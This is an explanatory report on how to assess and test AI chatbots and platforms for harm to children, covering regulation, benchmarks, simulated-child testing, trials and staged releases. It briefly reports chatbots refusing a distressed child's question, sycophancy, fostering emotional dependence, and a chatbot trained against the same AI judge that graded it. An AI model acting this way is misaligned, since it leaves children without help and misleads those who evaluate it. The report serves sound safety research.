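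Adults who work with harmed children can fill some of these gaps. De Troya and colleagues chose ombudsmen and civil society groups over welfare claimants partly because people who have been wronged often need this kind of help to make their case. For a companion chatbot, the equivalent might be a helpline counsellor, who has heard from children the company will never meet. But she hears only from children who call, so she can't replace the other participants.

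A privacy assessment covers only part of this analysis, though companies sometimes treat it as covering everything. European and British law requires them to assess risks to people before using personal data in ways likely to be high-risk. That assessment can cover harms other than loss of privacy, but only if they arise from the use of data. A homework tutor that ran entirely on a pupil's laptop and stored nothing would raise few concerns, yet it could still harm her learning by doing all her algebra for her.

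The two assessments can also conflict. The tutor's second requirement, to test what pupils can do alone, means collecting more information about each of them. The company could reduce the risk by keeping only the scores and deleting what the pupils wrote.

### Codes and laws

The table compares the main instruments, two of which are voluntary.

| Instrument | What it covers | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
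| 5Rights Children & AI Design Code | Foreseeable risks to children from an AI system | Every stage, from preparation to retirement | Nobody |
| UNICEF guidance on AI and children | Ten requirements for child-centred AI | Any stage | Nobody |
| UK Children's Code | Risks from using children's data | Before using the data | Data-protection regulator |
| UK Online Safety Act | Risks to children from harmful content, including the effect of features such as autoplay | Before significant changes, and kept up to date | Ofcom, the media regulator |
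| EU Digital Services Act | Serious risks from the largest platforms, including to minors | Every year, and before major new features | Independent auditors and the European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Effects of some high-risk systems on fundamental rights | Before first use | National authorities |

The 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (March 2025) sets out the most thorough process. It has nine stages, and the second, "intentions", is a natural place for a team to write down what the system will optimise. 5Rights hopes that regulators will adopt the code as a standard. UNICEF's guidance is in its third edition. According to UNRIC's *UNICEF: Guidance on AI and children*, this edition adds material on children's use of AI companions and comes with a checklist.

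The British duties bind companies but are narrower. The Children's Code applies to online services that children are likely to use. It took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. Under the Online Safety Act, existing services had to finish their first children's risk assessments by July 2025. The Act mentions features that affect how much children use a service, but it is mainly about harmful content, so it is not well suited to the case of a boy who loses sleep watching harmless videos.

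The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights assessment before certain high-risk systems come into use. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) says the duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on all users of a few kinds of system. The Act's high-risk list includes software that grades pupils or decides on admissions. A state school would therefore have to assess its grading software, but a company that sells a companion chatbot directly to teenagers would not have to assess the chatbot.

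Even the school does not have to comply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment which came into force that month had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Data-protection law may require a privacy assessment in the meantime.

Today, none of the binding duties in the table clearly requires the maker of the homework tutor to find out whether the tutor stops pupils learning. The tutor is not a huge platform, and its solutions are not harmful content. It might count as high-risk under the AI Act if it evaluates what pupils have learned, but not before December 2027. The voluntary codes would lead the company to consider the question, if it chose to use them.

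International bodies want more than this. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) sets out what UN agencies and other organisations expect of states and companies, though it does not bind any company. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Children are not test subjects*, one expectation is that AI systems that have not been rigorously tested for safety must never reach children.

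### Whether assessments change products

Companies have changed products in response to rules that require assessments. In the summer of 2021, shortly before companies had to comply with the UK Children's Code, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. 5Rights Foundation credits the code and similar laws elsewhere with "significant redesign of products". The timing supports this, although the companies were also under pressure from American politicians and the press. The code also restricts what companies may do with children's data and is enforced with fines, so assessments alone might have changed nothing.

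There is little direct evidence about child rights assessments, and no study in this literature compares products that went through one with similar products that did not. 5Rights Foundation's *CRIA Report* reviews the method's origins and implementation and calls it "highly valuable but underused". Its value is hard to confirm because it is little used.

*Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 188 AI systems for children. Developers had evaluated almost all of them solely by technical measures such as accuracy. A filter's accuracy is worth knowing, but as Wang and colleagues point out, it's doubtful that such measures can capture a child's long-term wellbeing.

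Documents are also a poor guide to what a product does. *ChildAI-Gov* (Sigalapalli, Liang and Crivellaro, 2026) used a language model and a keyword check to score 57 education companies' privacy and AI policies against British, European and UNICEF standards. None fully complied, and the average score was 44 out of 100. The paper also examined an audit in which experts had read the policies and used two of the products. About two-thirds of the experts' findings depended on evidence that no policy could supply, such as a chatbot giving unsafe replies. Two products are too few to establish the proportion, but a regulator who reads only documents will clearly miss a lot.

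Their study also shows how much a pass can depend on the examiner, which matters because companies that can choose their own examiner, human or otherwise, have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. When the researchers had the same model score the policies in one go, 25 of the 57 passed. The stricter grading instructions and the keyword check probably account for most of the difference between the two methods. The researchers attribute it largely to having tied each score to specific legal provisions, but removing the provisions from their own system raised the average by less than two points, compared with a gap of 29 points between the methods.

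### Companies that mark their own work

Critics say that a company assessing itself will find what it wants to find and file the result. Rismani and co-authors heard something similar when they interviewed 30 people who do this work at six companies in 2022. Some said that the teams who found a problem lacked the power to fix it, and that they had little time. The interviewees liked the structure of FMEA and STPA, but one product manager thought companies would need "an entirely new type of person" to use them. A company can also launch a product despite a warning, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o over its expert testers' doubts.

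The law can also make companies reluctant to look for hazards. One manager told the interviewers that teams were asking, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" A plaintiff can use a written list of hazards to prove that the company foresaw the harm, while a company with no list can say that it had no idea. A legal duty to assess removes most of the advantage of having no list, because having none then breaks the law. But a company can still formally meet the duty with a vague list that gives a plaintiff very little evidence.

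Dividing the work between the company and outsiders makes more sense than handing it all to outsiders. STPA requires knowing who decides what inside the company, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon chose their three systems partly because the teams that built them were willing to cooperate. The company can map its own system, while outsiders help to decide which losses to consider at the start and check the results at the end. The Digital Services Act provides for this final check through yearly audits, though the platforms pay the auditors. The European Commission can also disagree with an assessment, as it did in its preliminary findings on TikTok.

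Paperwork can also be useful. De Troya and colleagues cite research on algorithm registers which found that filling them in could be a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because officials had to find out what systems they had and what could go wrong with them. This benefit is greatest the first time and probably fades as people learn to copy last year's answers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends updating an assessment whenever the model, its provider or the way people use it changes materially, which means several times a year for a chatbot that gets a new model every few months.

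Regulators could discourage empty assessments by requiring each one to list what the company changed because of it, what it decided not to change and who made that decision. If a company assesses 20 products and lists no changes, either the products are all harmless or the assessments were not thorough. The requirements should also be specific enough for an outsider to check whether a product meets them. For example, anyone with an account can check whether a homework tutor gives full solutions to pupils who have not tried, but they could not test a statement such as "we consider the risk to learning to be low".

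## Testing for harm before and during release

A hazard analysis can list the ways a chatbot might harm a child, but it can't show how often each one happens. To find that out, a company has to test the product, first with written prompts, then with simulated children, then with a few real children, and finally during release. The early tests are cheap and put no child at risk, but they reveal the least about harm that builds up over months.

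### Scoring single messages

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Early benchmarks for child safety mostly measure whether a chatbot refuses to answer. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) wrote 299 questions that a child might ask about subjects such as sex, drugs and self-harm, some based on real pupils' chat logs. They tested six models on these questions under four sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the questions when told it was a teaching assistant for children, and 97.0% when told to stick to maths for 12-year-olds and avoid anything irrelevant. Adding an instruction to keep replies safe and appropriate for that age lowered the refusal rate to 89.3%, perhaps because the model then answered some questions gently instead of refusing.

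One pupil in the logs asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A chatbot would pass this kind of test even if it told her that it only did maths.

In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale, from a firm refusal with an explanation to active encouragement. On 200 prompts, the share of safe replies ranged from 71.5% for Mistral-7B to 95.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 1,283 prompts to 47 models and found that the more interactive models tended to be less age-appropriate for children (a correlation of −0.48). Companies have since replaced most of these models.

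Child-safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) rejected refusal as the measure of safety because a bare refusal can do harm. They suggested that a chatbot should ask about a child's situation when it is unclear.

In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models 500 prompts. The share of unacceptable replies ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. But only four of the twelve categories concern a child using the chatbot. The rest cover people who want help exploiting children, so the overall score largely measures misuse. On the emotional dependency prompts, Claude Fable 5 failed 17% and GPT-5.5 failed 44%. A dummy chatbot that gave the same apology every time passed 99.9% of the whole test, and Krishna-Kumar and colleagues expect developers to test for excessive refusal separately. They also acknowledge that testing with single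 messages misses risks that emerge gradually.

Companies can also train a model to pass a benchmark. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, built both a benchmark and a chatbot for children aged 7 to 11. The same AI judge shaped the chatbot's training and graded the results, so they also asked three people to compare its answers with those of a strong rival. Each person preferred the new chatbot in 53 to 56 of 90 cases, a much weaker result than near-perfect scores from an AI judge would suggest. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have kept some prompts private so that they can check whether later models have merely learned the public ones.

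### Conversations with simulated children

To test for harm that builds up over many replies, researchers have a second AI play the child in longer conversations. The most detailed test of this kind is in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by Mock, Chen and colleagues, who worked with 12 clinicians.

1. The clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with a teenager's circumstances, an opening message and facts to reveal later.
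2. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, responding to whatever the chatbot wrote.
3. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager accepted an offer of help in one copy and declined it in another.
4. Another model graded the chatbot on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied.

Researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half, they told the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and instructed it to put safety first and discourage dependence.

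| Criterion | Failures without the instruction | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

Without the instruction, the overall failure rate ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the copies, so these rates are higher than the share of single chats in which a teenager would see a failure. Some of the improvement was partial. On emotional dependence, the share of replies that only partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%.

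The copies are identical until they split, so any consistent difference afterwards comes from what the teenager did. When she turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction and by 1.6 with it. A test with an agreeable teenager would have missed most of this effect.

The conversations in Arif and colleagues' test lasted only five turns, but quality often fell, mainly because the chatbots became less supportive and refused more blandly. Harmful content did not generally increase, so a filter that checked only for such content would have missed this decline.

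Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, a child-safety benchmark. Stating the child's age raised models' scores by 26 points on average, so many models can treat children differently but don't by default. The models scored worst on the harms closest to ordinary use: 16% on academic dishonesty and 27% on attachment to the chatbot.

Companies add filters, memory and personas to a model, so researchers also need to test the finished product. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI posing as a child talked to 11 live apps, and an AI judge gave 47% of the 1,144 conversations a failing grade. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations. However, KORA held only four conversations per risk with each app, which is too few to compare two apps on a single risk. Common Sense Media tested Google's AI search features with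 accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds. One of these features, AI Mode, fully completed the homework that researchers gave it, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

Even 20 exchanges are only 40 messages, far fewer than the hundreds a day that Adam Raine's parents say he exchanged with ChatGPT. apgard, which builds safety tests for young people, planned a benchmark for late 2026 that follows signs of risk over time. A computer could simulate three months of nightly chats in an afternoon to show whether the chatbot became more possessive or less careful. But the simulation wouldn't show how the chats affect a child, because a simulated child loses sleep or drops her friends only if somebody writes that into the script.

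### How closely simulated children match real ones

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with simulated children in four age bands from 6 to 17. They made the younger ones more erratic by raising the randomness of word choices in the model simulating them, kept their messages shorter, and used records of real children's speech to limit their vocabulary. Chatbots scored 0.72 out of 1 for safety with the youngest band and 0.80 with the 9- to 11-year-olds.

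The simulated children resembled real ones in sentence length, variety of words and grammar. Murali and colleagues claim only that the simulated children are plausible, because no large collection of real conversations between children and AI exists to check them against. They argue that a chatbot that is unsafe with a plausible child is a concern even if the imitation is imperfect. This is right, but a chatbot could pass tests with simulated children and still be unsafe with real ones.

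Other checks have relied on adults' judgement. Clinicians called Mock and colleagues' simulated teenager very realistic in 7 of 12 ratings and mostly realistic in the other 5, but no teenagers checked it. Reviewers judged 70% of Arif and colleagues' simulated messages to be clearly childlike.

The best comparison of simulated users with real ones involves adults and customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, that researchers usually give to simulated customers. On a 100-point scale of likeness to real users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, and people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, volunteered information too early and seldom complained about mistakes, which made the software they were testing look better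 than it was. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies that found role-playing models too predictable and cooperative.

Mock and colleagues found that chatbots fail more often when teenagers push back. If simulated children push back less than real ones, tests with them probably understate the danger. Mock and colleagues partly solved this problem by scripting the resistance.

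Simulated children can also be used to test feeds, where the test accounts described earlier showed how quickly recommendations can narrow. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found little difference between what youth and adult accounts saw, though their results are preliminary. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of TikTok, acknowledges that its accounts were new, ran for ten days and had one interest each, unlike real teenagers' accounts. Newer test accounts use a language model to decide how to react to each post. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) bases its characters on survey data and compares each character with itself under different conditions, which should cancel out the model's own biases, but only if they are equally strong in each condition.

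Test results for feeds also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies after three years and found that the feed had changed significantly. Repeating them took about nine months of one person's work. A company can rerun its own tests with every update with much less work.

### Trials with real children

Finding out whether a product affects children's sleep, friendships or learning requires testing it with real children. American universities that run federally funded research on children need approval from an ethics board, which normally requires a parent's permission and the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. A company that tests its own product with its own money usually doesn't have to meet these requirements. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts it showed to about 689,000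 people, to find out whether this would affect their mood. It relied on its general terms instead of asking their permission, and the journal that published the study later expressed concern about consent.

Requiring a parent's permission protects most children, but it can distort a trial by keeping some children out of it. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because he is afraid of his father will not bring home a consent form, and he may be the kind of user most at risk. American rules let an ethics board waive parental permission in some cases where it would not protect the child, as long as another safeguard does.

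A trial should also measure how children do when they aren't using the product, because a tool's own records can make a harmful product look helpful, as they would have with the plain chatbot in the Turkish school. For a companion chatbot, useful measures include hours of sleep, time with friends and questionnaires about distress. Researchers should collect these before the trial and again some months after it starts, including from children who quit.

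Safety measures can change what a trial tests. In the British trial of an AI tutor, human tutors checked every message, which protected the pupils but means that the results apply to a supervised tutor, not to one a child uses alone at home.

### Releasing in stages

After finishing its trials, a company can still limit the damage from harms the trials missed. It can give a new version to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then half, and stop if those users do worse than the rest. It can also keep a small random group on the old version for a year or more, because effects can reverse, as they did when Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking.

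The company also needs a rule for when to stop. Many teams set limits on measures such as crashes and stop any launch that breaches one. A wellbeing limit could work the same way. But if the rule is "no statistically significant harm", a company can pass by testing too few children for any harm to reach significance. A better rule would require the company to show that any loss of wellbeing is smaller than a set amount, such as 0.05 standard deviations. If the change has no effect, the company would need about 6,300 children in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below that limit.

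### An average gain that hurts one child in ten

Suppose a change to an app raises the wellbeing scores of 90% of children by 1 point and lowers those of the other 10% by 5. The average effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, so the change passes any test based on the average, although it hurts a tenth of the children. Testing more children will only make the company more confident that the average has risen.

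Each child gets only one version, so no one can see which children lost 5 points, but the harm still shows in the distribution of scores. Suppose scores normally follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and a score below 40 is a serious concern. The change raises the share of children below 40 from 2.3% to 2.8%. The table shows how many children a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% significance level.

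| What the company looks for | Children needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Higher average score | About 2,600 |
| More children below 40 | About 12,300 |
| Lower scores among the vulnerable tenth, if it knows who they are | About 160, including 16 from that tenth |

A trial with 3,000 children in each group would probably detect the benefit but miss the harm. If the tenth who are harmed are children who were already lonely, a short questionnaire before the trial could identify them, and a small study would then be enough to detect the harm.

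The company has to choose such groups in advance. If it checks 20 groups that the change does not affect, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparently significant result by luck.

### Why small trials miss rare harms

Now suppose that 1.0% of teenagers develop a serious problem, such as an eating disorder, within a year, and a new feature raises this to 1.2%. If a million teenagers use it, 2,000 more become ill. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the rise) at the 5% level, the number needed in each group is

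n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.010 and 0.012, the squared term is 7.84, the bracket is about 0.0218 and the bottom line is 0.000004, which gives about 43,000 teenagers in each group.

In a trial with 1,000 participants in each group, the expected result would be 10 cases in one group and 12 in the other, and the chance of detecting that increase would be only about 6%. Researchers could truthfully report that they found no evidence of harm, but this would provide almost no reassurance. For an outcome that affects one teenager in 10,000, detecting the same 20% increase would require about 4.3 million participants in each group, so even the largest platforms would struggle to test for an effect on suicide.

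Testers can count a warning sign that is more common than the harm itself, such as messages that their software flags for self-harm. This makes a trial feasible, but the sign is only a proxy, and a company could lower the count by making teenagers less willing to write about how they feel. Large platforms can easily put 43,000 teenagers in each group during a staged release, which a university usually can't do.

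### What companies did with unwelcome results

In Meta's Project Mercury, people felt better after a week off Facebook. This is the clearest public case of a company's own test pointing to harm. Meta called off further work and says the method was flawed, which would be a good reason to run a better trial.

Companies made other decisions on weaker evidence. Hiding like counts did so little for Instagram users that the company's 2021 decision to make it optional was defensible. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, but it had no sycophancy test whose results could have blocked the launch.

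These cases are a poor sample. A company that found harm in a test and quietly dropped the feature would leave no public record, so nobody knows how often that happens.

### The ethics of experimenting on children

It would be wrong to give children a version of an app that researchers expect to hurt them, however useful the results. Children cannot fully consent, and a parent's permission does not reduce the harm. Medical researchers usually assign people to treatments at random only when experts do not know which treatment is better, and the same condition makes sense for testing apps on children.

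If children already use a product, a trial can often avoid exposing them to new dangers by removing a feature, such as switching off autoplay for a random half of teenagers. If a company is introducing a safeguard, it can give it to a randomly chosen group first and compare that group with the rest until everyone has it. New products are harder to test. A company can begin with adults and older teenagers, but their results may not apply to a 12-year-old.

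Supporters of trials argue that releasing a product without one is an uncontrolled experiment. Every user gets the product, so there is no comparison group, and often nobody is responsible for stopping the experiment. Neugnot-Cerioli observes that companies release AI systems faster than developmental researchers can gather long-term evidence. If a chatbot harms one child in a hundred, giving it to 5,000 children in a trial harms 50, while releasing it untested to five million harms 50,000, possibly without anyone finding out.

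One reply is that families choose a product, whereas an experimenter assigns it. This difference matters for an app that a parent picks and pays for, but much less for software that a school requires or an update that arrives overnight, as the GPT-4o update did. A stronger reply is that the argument covers only the choice between a trial and an untested release. If conversations with simulated children have already revealed a serious danger, the company should fix it before any real child uses the product, in a trial or otherwise. But while the product is delayed, pupils who would have learned more from a good AI tutor go without it.

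### Data for outside researchers

Outsiders can test a chatbot with simulated children, but they can't see how real children use it. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised records so that researchers can find out what children ask, when they show distress and how their reliance changes over time. The Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' access to data apply only to very large platforms, so they don't cover a small companion app.

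Removing names from children's real chat logs is not enough to make the logs safe to publish. Ten of the eleven apps that KORA tested accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine and gave no warning, so real logs probably contain the same kind of detail.

Stricter anonymisation can also make data useless for studying harm that develops slowly. Khoo and colleagues analysed more than 26,000 prompts to teaching chatbots, but the records did not identify pupils, even by a code. The researchers could see that somebody had asked about being a mistake, but not whether the same child returned the next night or how many children had written the prompts.

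Giving each child a random code would solve this, but it would also make children easier to identify, because a year of one child's messages reveals much more than a single message. A reasonable compromise is for researchers to work on the company's computers, or on an independent body's, and take away only totals. They would also need to know which version of the product each child had, so that they could compare the groups in a staged release themselves and look for children whose results differ from the average.
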